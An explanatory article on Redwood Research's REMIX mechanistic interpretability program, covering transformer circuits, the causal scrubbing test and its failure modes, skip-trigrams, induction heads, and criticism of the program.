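# Circuit research from Redwood Research's REMIX program, 2022–2023

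## The REMIX program and what it published

REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, was a month-long research program that Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization in Berkeley, California, first ran in the winter of 2022–23. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a neural network's learned weights and internal activity, the procedure it uses to turn an input into an output. REMIX participants tried to explain how small language models produce particular behaviors, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in a text, and which parts of the model are responsible. Redwood's staff had already done a few investigations of this kind and wanted to find out whether several dozen people, with or without experience in the field, could do many more at once.

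### What a transformer does with a text

These models are transformers, the design used by nearly all modern language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote the steps between the input tokens and the logits in a form that is slow to run but easier to analyze. Much of the terminology of circuit research comes from that paper.

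The computation starts with an embedding matrix $W_E$, which replaces each token with a vector of some hundreds of numbers in a small model or tens of thousands in a large one. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream itself only carries information between layers, so one layer can store information in a few dimensions for a much later layer to use. At the end, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into logits.

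Ordinary transformers alternate between two kinds of layer. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles each position separately and passes its vector through many nonlinear units called neurons. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Their outputs are added together, so a researcher can examine or disable one head separately from the others.

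What a single head adds to the stream at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The formula splits the head into two halves. The matrix product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what attending to a token does to the output. The attention shares come from the QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, which gives every pair of positions a score, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. (Real models also use a scaling constant and information about position.) Softmax then turns the scores into shares that sum to one. An earlier token can therefore lose attention merely because some other token in the text scores higher.

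### Circuits, and the case for starting small

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behavior. Shortly before REMIX, Redwood researchers had described one in GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from OpenAI. When a sentence introduces Bob and Alice and then breaks off after "Alice gave an apple to", the model continues with "Bob" rather than "Alice". The researchers named this behavior indirect object identification. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) puts the circuit at 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads pass along the correct name's position instead of the name itself.

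In the same investigation, the researchers found that GPT-2 small could still do the task almost as well after they removed the circuit's influence, because other heads changed their behavior and made up for the loss. They could not explain why or how the heads did this. Removing a part and looking for damage can therefore badly understate what that part was doing.

GPT-2 small is already a large object to take apart by hand. Elhage and colleagues started lower, with attention-only transformers of at most two layers, which have no MLP layers at all. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers. One reason for leaving out the MLPs was that the team had made much less headway with them, which they counted as a major weakness of the work. The other was algebra. A model with no layers is just $W_U W_E$, and since it sees only the current token, the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which,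 as "Obama" follows "Barack". Add one attention layer and the logits at position $i$ become

$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

where $t_j$ stands for the token at position $j$ and $h$ runs over the heads. Each term is a path from one token to the output, and a researcher can study it separately. For every head, the QK and OV circuits turn into two tables with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. One table gives the attention score for each pair of tokens, and the other gives the effect of attending to a token on the logit of every possible next token.

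From this, Elhage and colleagues concluded that a one-layer attention-only transformer amounts to a table of such word pairs plus a set of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram is a pattern of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B together change the odds that C comes next. With a second layer, heads can build on the output of other heads, and induction heads appear. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text, an induction head predicts B when A recurs. REMIX participants would later work on both skip-trigrams and induction heads.

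### How Redwood planned the program

Redwood Research announced REMIX in October 2022 and expected to accept 30 to 50 people. Most would come to Berkeley for at least a month in December, January or both, and Redwood would pay for their time, travel and housing. Applicants needed some Python and linear algebra but no background in interpretability, and Redwood was keen on people who had done experiments in fields such as economics, biology or physics. A few participants would arrive early, stay about two months and lead teams. Participants didn't need a research plan because staff would direct the research by default.

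The first week was training. Participants would learn Redwood's software for manipulating a network's internals on Monday and reproduce known results about induction heads in a small language model on Tuesday. On Wednesday they would examine the same heads with causal scrubbing, Redwood's new method for testing an explanation of a model's behavior. Thursday's exercise was a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and Friday's was indirect object identification. After that, small groups would each look for the mechanism behind a similar behavior, probably in GPT-2 small. They would explore the model to form a hypothesis, test and refine it, and read and criticize other groups' findings.

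Redwood thought dozens of newcomers could do this research at once mainly because of causal scrubbing, which automatically derives an extensive set of tests from a proposed explanation. Until then, in Redwood's view, the bottleneck had been the lack of a clear standard of evidence for explanations, so a large group would have produced many unreliable claims. Causal scrubbing can reject an explanation but can't confirm one. Redwood judged that it would still make many people's work much faster to review, and planned to require it for all serious research that participants submitted internally. Redwood also had its recent case studies to point to, and a software library that made complicated experiments quick to specify.

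Redwood also had a scientific reason to want many cases. It had several findings about one behavior in one model but little idea how often they held elsewhere. More cases would show whether different models implement the same behavior in similar ways, and any of them might reveal something as interesting as induction heads.

In the announcement, Redwood said it also wanted to train people, perhaps hire some of them, and practice running a large collaboration in case AI safety ever needed a huge one. Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, wrote that he expected the research to repay the program's cost but that there were strong reasons for skepticism. He added that the decision was based partly on the "more boring, capacity-building considerations" of training, hiring and practice.

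Shlegeris also questioned Redwood's choice of behaviors to study. Redwood had picked ones it expected to be easy to explain, a practice he called "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys only where the light is good. He suspected that tasks like indirect object identification, where the model runs a simple algorithm, are exceptions, and that models mostly rely on "huge piles of correlations and heuristics". As evidence, he cited an early attempt at Redwood to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was". The choice seemed to depend on many small effects.

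Ryan Greenblatt, who did that work, has since described it in more detail with Shlegeris in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt took models of two to four layers and split their computation into the contributions of individual words, then second-order corrections, then third-order ones. Greenblatt found many heuristics, such as slightly more attention to capitalized words, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics other than training another model. Most of this research was never published, and some of it used unusual architectures chosen to make the decomposition easier, so it is hard to say how far it generalizes. But choosing between "is" and "was" is a relatively large part of what a small language model has to get right, and nobody selected the task for being tractable, so it is a useful counterweight to the cleaner circuits.

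### The public record

Few public works name REMIX. Shlegeris reported participants' results in a post on skip-trigrams. Alexandre Variengien, a coauthor of the indirect object identification paper, relayed another REMIX finding in a comment about induction heads. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, who wrote "Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing," used the program's teaching materials and thank Redwood for them.

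Two papers credit the program. One, by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Variengien, is about how GPT-2 small picks a number greater than another. The other, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, introduces ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits. Conmy and colleagues write that their work "would not have been possible without the generous support of Redwood Research" through REMIX, and they thank Oliver Hayman for working on an earlier prototype during the program. These acknowledgments don't establish that ACDC itself was developed during the month in Berkeley.

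Another project is public only as a recorded conversation. In *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and coauthor of the 2021 framework, advises Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain, a REMIX team studying memorization in GPT-2 small. Nanda was holding such calls with several teams and published the recording of this one.

| Work | Authors | Subject | Link to REMIX |
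|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-trigram post (2023) | Buck Shlegeris | One-layer attention-only transformers | Redwood staff member reports participants' results |
| Comment on induction heads | Alexandre Variengien | Induction heads | Reports a REMIX finding |
| "Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing" (2023) | Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues | Weaknesses of the test | Authors thank Redwood for access to REMIX materials |
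| Greater-than paper (2023) | Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu, Alexandre Variengien | A circuit in GPT-2 small | Credits the program |
| *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* | Arthur Conmy and colleagues | Automated search for circuits | Credits REMIX support; prototype dates from the program |
| Recorded advising call | Nanda, with Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain | Memorization in GPT-2 small | REMIX team discusses its project |

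Two related works are easy to mistake for REMIX output. The path patching paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues came from Redwood in the same period and covers similar ground, a two-layer attention-only transformer and GPT-2, but there is no good basis for counting it as REMIX work. Its acknowledgements don't mention REMIX, and all four authors list Redwood as their affiliation, though two give university email addresses, which would fit with their having come through a short program. The "docstring" circuit, another frequently cited result in a small attention-only model, came from a different training program, SERI MATS.

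### Criticism and second thoughts

In the spring of 2023, anonymous critics of Redwood criticized REMIX as part of a wider public complaint about the organization. They wrote that Redwood had scaled up with REMIX before it had a research agenda it was confident in, and that many of the projects had too little research mentorship and failed in ways that more mentorship could have prevented. They also understood that Redwood planned to drop this line of research within about six months, and asked whether the program had made sense even on optimistic assumptions. They based the claim about mentorship on private conversations and named no projects, so outsiders cannot check it. Their more general complaint, that Redwood never made much of its research public, is consistent with the small number of entries in the table above.

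Redwood's leadership replied that trying to grow too quickly had been the organization's most important error so far, and agreed that its rate of research output was too low, though the reply did not discuss REMIX by name. It disputed the critics' ranking of Redwood's work, and held that causal scrubbing mattered substantially more than the indirect object identification paper the critics had praised. The critics' case looks weaker on training. By then Redwood's bootcamps, REMIX and its wider applicant pool had together supplied three employees and two people on work trials to ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. How many of the five came through REMIX is unclear.

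Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that they were already much more pessimistic about interpretability when REMIX began, before most participants arrived. During a week-long break in December 2022, Shlegeris reconsidered whether the approach deserved so much of Redwood's effort and became more skeptical. For most of the concrete uses the two could think of, there seemed to be an easier method that didn't need a human-readable explanation of the model's workings. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have done interpretability at all or, failing that, should have worked like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many small things and reporting what they saw. Hindsight may have influenced some of this account, but the "streetlight" passage shows that some of the doubt existed in October.

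They were also shaken by the results of causal scrubbing, the test that REMIX participants were supposed to run on their own work. Redwood had used it to score a variety of existing interpretability explanations, including some it had believed were good, and the scores were unimpressive.

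## How causal scrubbing tests an explanation, and where it fails

Causal scrubbing needs a precise explanation because a program must use it to work out which changes to the model should be harmless. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues build an explanation from three parts. The first is a graph of the model's actual computation, ending with the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The second is an interpretation graph, a simpler diagram in which each node computes something a person can understand. The third is a mapping that assigns each node of the interpretation graph to its own node in the model and preserves the connections between them. Anything in the model that the mapping leaves out counts as irrelevant to the behavior.

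Suppose a model receives three numbers and outputs true or false. Components A, B and C each process the numbers, and component D combines their outputs. A researcher proposes that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, and D checks whether either test succeeded. In this explanation, C and the third number play no part.

### Running the test

If the explanation is right, many of the model's internal activations should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing tests this with resampling ablation, which replaces an activation with the one the model computes on another input. For a component in the mapping, that input must be equivalent according to the explanation. For example, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both first numbers are above 3. The same swap isn't allowed for B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is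 not. For a component outside the mapping, such as C, the replacement can come from any input.

The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as it can, working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. Its label is the correct answer for this run.
2. Look at the components that feed directly into the output. For each one in the mapping, draw a new input that agrees with the reference on whatever that component supposedly computes.
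3. For all the components outside the mapping that feed into the same place, draw one random input and take their activations from it.
4. Treat each input drawn in step 2 as the new reference for its component, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on whatever feeds into that component, until nothing is left but the raw input.
5. Compute the output, record the loss, and average over many runs.

If the reference input is (5, 6, 7), D should compute that at least one number is above 3, so the algorithm might draw (8, 0, 4), for which this is also true. To compute D's activation, it takes A's activation from an input whose first number is above 3, B's from an input whose second number is not, and C's from any input. When it computes A's activation, it takes the second and third numbers from another random input. In the end, the reference supplies little except the label. Chan and colleagues prove that this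 procedure produces the most random (maximum-entropy) mixture of inputs in which each node of the interpretation graph still receives its usual joint distribution of values.

Earlier researchers had usually disabled a component by setting its output to zero or to its average. Chan and colleagues object that this shows how a slightly different model would perform without the component, when the question is whether the component carries information the behavior depends on. They imagine a model that normally relies on modules M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 when M2 outputs zero. If a researcher sets M2's output to zero, M3 takes over and M2 looks useless. If the researcher instead replaces M2's output with its output on another input, the model uses the wrong information and performs worse. The attention heads in GPT-2 small that compensated for missing ones pose a similar difficulty.

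### Scoring an explanation

The usual score is loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the untouched model's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after all the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss when researchers shuffle the correct labels. A perfect explanation scores 100%. Shuffling the labels produces a higher loss than a suitably hedged uninformed guess would, which makes scores look better. Scores can also go above 100% or below zero. Chan and colleagues use the percentage to help compare explanations and don't think it means much as a fraction.

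Redwood researchers tested causal scrubbing on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model's own loss was close to zero, and the random baseline was 4.30. In their first explanation, two heads check that there are equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The scrubbed loss was 0.52, giving a score of 88%, the share of the gap between the baseline and the model's loss that was recovered. They then added that the first two heads also check whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis, and the score rose to 93%. A much more detailed account of how the heads get their information scored only 72%. A high score does not show that an explanation is complete. The first explanation scored 88% despite leaving out a check, because scrubbing barely lowers the score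 when the proposed feature and the real one nearly always agree.

Causal scrubbing suited a program as large as REMIX because its tests follow automatically from the explanation. Chan and colleagues wanted something like property-based testing in software, where a program generates test cases from a statement of what the code should do. They compared the longer-term goal to type systems, which catch errors in large codebases without anyone having to trust every programmer.

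Redwood's researchers did not expect to get the equivalent of a proof checker. They thought that probably no efficient algorithm could reject every false explanation. *Causal Scrubbing*, the forum version of their write-up, compares interpretability to reasoning in which a better argument can always overturn a good one later.

Before REMIX began, one commenter hoped the program would show whether causal scrubbing could find circuits as well as verify them, and how often well-meaning people would get false positives. The same commenter worried that the test was too strict a standard for a circuit. Another replied that finding circuits had been easy so far. Researchers could resample each component in turn, keep those whose resampling hurt performance most, and then repeat the process on the components that fed into them. ACDC later automated a similar search.

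### A real circuit under the test

The indirect object identification circuit gave some support to that worry. Variengien scrubbed it as part of his work at Redwood. He measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. He ran paths outside the circuit on a sentence with the same template but random names.

The first experiment scrubbed all the attention heads outside the circuit but let every MLP layer act on any path, since the original paper had not studied the MLPs. The logit difference fell to 1.854, about 50% of the original. The second, stricter experiment let only specified inputs to the circuit draw freely on the rest of the model, and kept only direct connections between heads inside the circuit. The logit difference was then 0.831, or 22% of the original.

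The results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.127 in both experiments. If Variengien's 100 samples were independent, the standard error of each average is about 0.2, so both the effect the circuit retains and the part it loses are real. But the average predicts little about any single sentence. He suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model.

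The original paper had reported that the circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. Variengien gave two reasons for the gap. First, the paper replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, which did less damage here than resampling. Second, it kept or removed whole heads, so a late head in the circuit could still receive an earlier head's correct output through paths the explanation didn't include. Scrubbing cuts those paths. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to seriously doubt the paper's claims. The circuit may still be one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behavior, but many other paths matter, and nobody had a short description of them.

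### False explanations that pass

Nobody knows the correct explanation of GPT-2 small's behavior in advance, so a low score could reflect a bad explanation or a bad test. To avoid this ambiguity, Scheurer and colleagues built small computations by hand in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (March 2023), so they knew exactly how each one worked. They then used causal scrubbing to test true and false explanations of these computations. A scrubbed loss well above the original loss should count against an explanation (one sentence in the post has this reversed).

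Their first computation added four digits one at a time in a fixed order. The researchers wrote 24 explanations, one for each possible order, and scrubbed each with 10,000 resamples. The correct order had a loss of 0, against 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, since their sum stays the same. Other changes raised the loss, and explanations with more wrong steps had higher losses, so the score measured what it was meant to in this setting. An explanation with the wrong first pair has a higher loss because it lets the algorithm draw inputs that agree on that pair's sum but differ on the sum of the pair the computation actually adds.

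Causal scrubbing can fail to distinguish two explanations with the same input-output behavior. For example, quicksort and mergesort both sort a list, so an explanation with a single node labeled "sorts the list" fits either. Scheurer and colleagues built a computation that tests a property of two digits, then described it as a different calculation that always gives the same answer. Both descriptions had a scrubbed loss of 0. A commenter pointed out that the limit applies to each node separately. If an explanation breaks quicksort into several steps and maps each to part of the model, a model that uses mergesort should fail the test. The remedy is therefore a more detailed explanation, though Scheurer and colleagues found the problem easy to miss when one algorithm seemed the obvious choice. Two methods that agree on the tested inputs may also behave very differently on others.

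A worse failure is that explanations with the wrong input-output behavior can also pass. In one example, the correct answer is whether two bits differ, the model always returns the first bit, and the explanation is that it returns the second. The model is wrong half the time both before and after scrubbing, which Scheurer and colleagues count as 100% of the loss recovered. But the example is weaker evidence than it seems, because shuffled labels give the same error, so the formula for loss recovered divides zero by zero.

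Their second example avoids that problem. Each input is a list of numbers. The last is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the rest are digits from 0 to 9. The correct answer is the sum, but the model always returns the sum plus 2, so its average absolute error is 2. The false explanation is that the model ignores the last number. Scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random. If $S$ is the sum of the other numbers, there are four equally likely cases:

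| Real last number | Replacement | Correct answer | Scrubbed output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | $S+1$ | $S+3$ | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | $S-1$ | $S+1$ | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | $S+1$ | $S+1$ | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | $S-1$ | $S+3$ | 4 |

The error is 2 in 50% of cases, 0 in 25% and 4 in 25%, so the average is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2$$

The scrubbed model's average error equals the unscrubbed model's. Measured against the error of 6 from shuffled labels, the false explanation therefore recovers 100% of the loss. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. The replacements reduce the error on some inputs and increase it on others, and these changes offset each other in the average. The exact match depends on the choice of loss. With squared error, the average would rise from 4 to 6, and the test would show a difference.

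Cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes, since a perfect model has no errors for a lucky replacement to correct. Chan and colleagues had already described the general weakness before Scheurer and colleagues presented cancellation as a new failure mode. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, which is more extreme, a model has to guess the last bit of a hash, a scrambled version of a number that it doesn't know how to compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and abstain in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points.

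The false explanation is that the model guesses in easy rounds and knows the answer in hard ones. Scrubbing may therefore replace a hard round's input with any input for which the explanation gives the same answer. Half of these are easy rounds in which the model happened to guess that bit, so in hard rounds the scrubbed model answers correctly half the time and averages 5 points. Its average in easy rounds falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but its overall average rises to about 2.6. The overall average rises because the replacements allowed by the explanation give the model correct answers. Chan and colleagues considered most such cases too contrived for an honest researcher to propose. They worried more about automated searches, which could find such cases by optimizing the score.

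### Repairing the test

In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a member of the team behind the method described it as checking a particularly aggressive prediction of an explanation, that making all the permitted swaps together will leave average performance unchanged. False explanations can make true predictions, so passing proves little, and the commenter regretted that the team had called the method a test of explanations. The commenter also had little sympathy for the complaint that the bar was too high, because an explanation whose prediction fails has something wrong with it, even if it is hard to say how bad a middling score is.

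Shlegeris proposed a tougher version, in which researchers would look for the subset of permitted swaps that makes the explanation look worst, since any subset should also be harmless. He thought this was equivalent to letting an adversary add details to the explanation, then allowing only the swaps that both the original and the additions permit. Chan and colleagues had suggested a similar contest, in which a large change in the score would show that the original explanation had left out something important. They had no solution for cases where the adversary needs to divide the model in a way incompatible with the original explanation.

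One of the post's authors expected the adversarial version to catch their examples, but whether it catches the sum with an offset depends on the details. Whatever the adversary adds, random draws still turn +1 into −1 as often as the reverse, and the average error stays at 2. Another commenter's variant, which chooses the single worst replacement and uses it every time, works better. Always substituting +1 gives errors of 2 and 4, which average 3, so the false explanation fails. However, as the post's author noted, a worst-case score is probably less informative about how wrong an explanation is.

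Scheurer and colleagues recommended the simpler step of looking at the loss on individual samples, which makes the errors of 0 and 4 in the offset example easy to see. Researchers at Redwood told them they had started doing this. Another reader wanted to go further and compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original model's, instead of comparing how well each model's outputs match the labels.

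The objection was that an explanation of why a model performs well shouldn't have to reproduce any random noise in the model's output. The reader answered that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset could be crucial on another, so an explanation that ignored it would misrepresent how the model generalizes. This seems right if the aim is to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, which is also what the objector wanted explanations for. The simpler score is enough for explaining an average on a fixed dataset.

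### How high the bar should be

These repairs don't settle what score is good enough. Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debated this in a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (December 2023). Greenblatt put the threshold for large models at about 99% of performance. He roughly estimated that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, relative to simple word statistics, would account for performance no better than GPT-3.5's. An explanation could therefore score 90% and cover only abilities that raise no safety concern. Shlegeris pointed out that if the baseline is a model whose output has been replaced by its average, even GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4.

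Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but was not convinced that explanations need anything like 99%. He suspected that the differences that matter for safety lie in a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails. The best explanation he could then offer of a component's role across ordinary text was for a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying. That explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect, or 30–40% in a more specific version. Shlegeris did not regard 30–40% as a complete explanation.

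They also disagreed about what a low score means. Nanda thought the ablations might cause some of the lost performance, since any replacement, even resampling, puts the model in a slightly unnatural state. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation could be wrong. Variengien's result fits either reading. Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around an explanation, which might compensate for the harmless disruption. But the retrained parts could also learn to compensate for a bad explanation.

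More recently, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined quantity, and makes falsifiability part of its definition of the field. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for research that it can check on measurable proxy tasks. Chan and colleagues had recommended supplementing causal scrubbing with a similar check, using the explanation to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar data or to construct inputs that make the model fail.

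## Skip-trigrams and induction heads in attention-only models

Elhage and colleagues reduced the one-layer attention-only transformer to skip-trigrams and bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens), and claimed that a researcher could read both from the weights without running the model. In one skip-trigram they found, "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the odds of "nes", as in Knesset. They compared this understanding to knowing the weights of a giant linear regression, which is too large to hold in mind but whose algorithm is no mystery.

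Elhage and colleagues also found that if a head raises the odds of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it splits each skip-trigram between its QK and OV circuits. They called such errors bugs. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes to reduce them with a type of attention that scores three tokens jointly.

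A single head can't represent an arbitrary list of skip-trigrams. In February 2023, Shlegeris wrote that attention can also do things that no list of skip-trigrams can, a point he credited to Tao Lin and Ryan Greenblatt.

### Four strings that defeat skip-trigrams

Shlegeris imagined a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the fourth character from the first three. The answer depends on the combination of the first two characters. No single character helps, because the answer is T half the time after A, and likewise after B, C or D.

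Skip-trigrams fail here because their effects on the logits simply add up. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts by which seeing each letter raises the logit of T relative to F, and let $q$ be the contribution of Q, which is always the current token. Correct predictions require

$$a+c+q>0,\quad b+d+q>0,\quad a+d+q<0,\quad b+c+q<0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $a+b+c+d+2q>0$, but adding the last two gives $a+b+c+d+2q<0$, so no choice of weights works. Letting each skip-trigram specify the position of the earlier token doesn't help, since each letter appears in only one position.

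A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the problem. When the model reaches Q, the heads behave as follows:

| Token attended to | Head 1: attention score | Head 1: writes | Head 2: attention score | Head 2: writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | nothing | very high | nothing |
| B | very high | nothing | very low | nothing |
| C | zero | T | zero | F |
| D | zero | F | zero | T |
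| Q | very low | nothing | very low | nothing |

In a string that starts with A, head 1 puts almost no attention on A or Q, so nearly all of it goes to C or D and the head writes the right answer. Head 2 attends to A and writes nothing. If the string starts with B, the heads swap roles. This works because softmax makes tokens compete for attention. Shlegeris added that, for any fixed length, there are functions that a one-layer model can express even with a single head but skip-patterns of that length can't. He thought ordinary training would probably find the two-head solution easily, though he didn't report training a model on it.

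He also concluded that the weights are harder to read than Elhage and colleagues had suggested. The low score for A in head 1 makes sense only alongside the scores for C and D. He gave a hypothetical example of a head that predicts related nouns in news articles but is turned off in computer code, where it attends strongly to Python keywords and writes nothing. Someone who read its skip-trigrams one at a time would not see that the keywords turn the head off.

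### What REMIX participants found, and the replies

The counterexample leaves open whether skip-trigrams are a good approximation of models trained on real text. Some REMIX participants investigated this, and Shlegeris reported that bigrams and skip-trigrams together described the model "somewhat but not excellently". He gave no figures and didn't say which model they used or how they measured the fit. He said a clearer account might follow, and that he had no idea whether the approximation was useful for interpretability in practice.

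This is too little to judge how far real one-layer models depart from the approximation. The nearest available numbers are for ordinary language models. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Nguyen (2024) built rules from short token sequences in the training text and matched a model's top prediction up to 68–79% of the time. But Nguyen picked the best rule separately for each prediction, which makes matching much easier than using one fixed table.

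Chris Olah of Anthropic, a coauthor of the 2021 framework, welcomed the example and described the effect as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to protein binding, where a table of affinities is correct, but predicting what happens also requires knowing which proteins are present, because a protein with a high affinity can block another from binding. He had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realized that competition could produce this behavior. He also said the framework's phrase "independent skip-trigram models" referred to separate heads, and that he hadn't meant to claim the skip-trigrams within a head act independently.

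This reply resolves the mathematical disagreement. The QK and OV tables, together with the softmax rule, determine what a one-layer model outputs. Shlegeris's point is still a valid objection to the idea that made the tables look so easy to read, which is that each entry has a meaning of its own.

Nanda thought such models clearly do more than skip-trigrams, but wasn't sure how much this mattered in practice. He listed other things he presumed they do. Their attention to a token may fall with distance, which would suit a phrase like "keep … in mind". One skip-trigram may stop another from firing. A model may detect, for example, that the text is code and raise the odds of all tokens common in code. It may also use the previous token regardless of the current one, which would help to tell "can't" from "don't" when the tokenizer splits off the ending.

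Nanda also pointed out that a head can control how much its output depends on the number of times a token is repeated. Suppose a head attends only to copies of A and to a marker at the start of the text. If A's attention score is 10 and the marker's is 0, a single A gets more than 99.99% of the attention, so further copies change almost nothing. If A's score is 0 and the marker's is 5, one copy gets about 0.7% and two together get about 1.3%, so the effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. A plain list of skip-trigrams doesn't distinguish these cases.

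In the comments on *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, one reader speculated that Anthropic's researchers had misunderstood one of their own small models because they kept treating it as a set of skip-trigrams.

### Do narrow explanations mislead?

More broadly, Shlegeris was skeptical of any attempt to understand a model without reference to its inputs, because its internals are so closely tied to facts about the data. Olah agreed that data helps, much as it helps to watch an unfamiliar program run. "Keep … in bay" is also a bug only in relation to the data, since in the weights it looks like any other skip-trigram. But Olah mainly wanted to know whether models would be safe on unfamiliar inputs, and he worried that explanations built on a narrow set of inputs would fail on others. He thought much of the work around causal scrubbing was vulnerable to this problem.

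His example came from Anthropic's early days, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting patterns and began to form partial explanations. These failed when he went back to the full range of training text, because the components he thought he understood were also doing other things, often as their main function. He stressed that this investigation was casual and much less rigorous than causal scrubbing. But more rigor on the narrow inputs wouldn't have solved the problem, since an explanation can pass every test on arithmetic without explaining what the same components do in prose.

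A Redwood researcher asked whether Olah thought studying a real model on narrow inputs was any better than studying a small model trained on those inputs. The researcher mostly doubted it, and thought a sensible default was to choose a set of inputs, train a model on them and interpret the result. Indirect object identification also seemed a marginal task for GPT-2 small, judging by the tens of thousands of web passages the researcher had skimmed. One reason to keep studying narrow cases is that people will want to know why a model behaved strangely in one, though the explanation will probably have to mention the model's behavior elsewhere.

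Olah said he might prefer the small model. Real language models appear to use superposition, representing more features than they have neurons or dimensions, so several circuits share the same components. A model that has learned only one task has fewer circuits to disentangle, although it is unclear how well findings from it apply to larger models.

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) later trained small attention-only models on indirect object identification. Each input contained two names, a repetition of one of them and a separator, and the model then had to produce the other name. With six possible names, there were only 60 sequences. A one-layer model with a single head put about 50% probability on each of the two names, while two heads were enough for perfect accuracy. One head mostly added up the two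 names, and the other mostly contributed the correct name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name canceled out. The circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads. Adhikari argues that circuits in broadly trained models may be overly complex because those models perform many tasks. But GPT-2 also handles varied sentences, whereas every training batch for the small model contained all 60 sequences.

Adhikari also argues that the result supports Shlegeris because skip-trigrams can't do the task. But they seem able to do it if they can depend on position, as Shlegeris's can. They could add one point to the logit of each name in the first two positions and subtract one for the name in the third. The correct name would then get 1, and every other name would get 0. Without position information, the two-head model's accuracy was only about 70%. Shlegeris's four strings are therefore a better demonstration of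 what softmax adds.

### Two definitions of an induction head

In the same discussion, another commenter objected that the induction-head explanation had itself been found on particular inputs. Olah moderately disagreed, saying he had informally looked at many random examples and believed that most induction heads mainly do induction. Part of the difficulty is that "induction head" has two meanings, which Variengien separated in *Some common confusion about induction heads* (March 2023).

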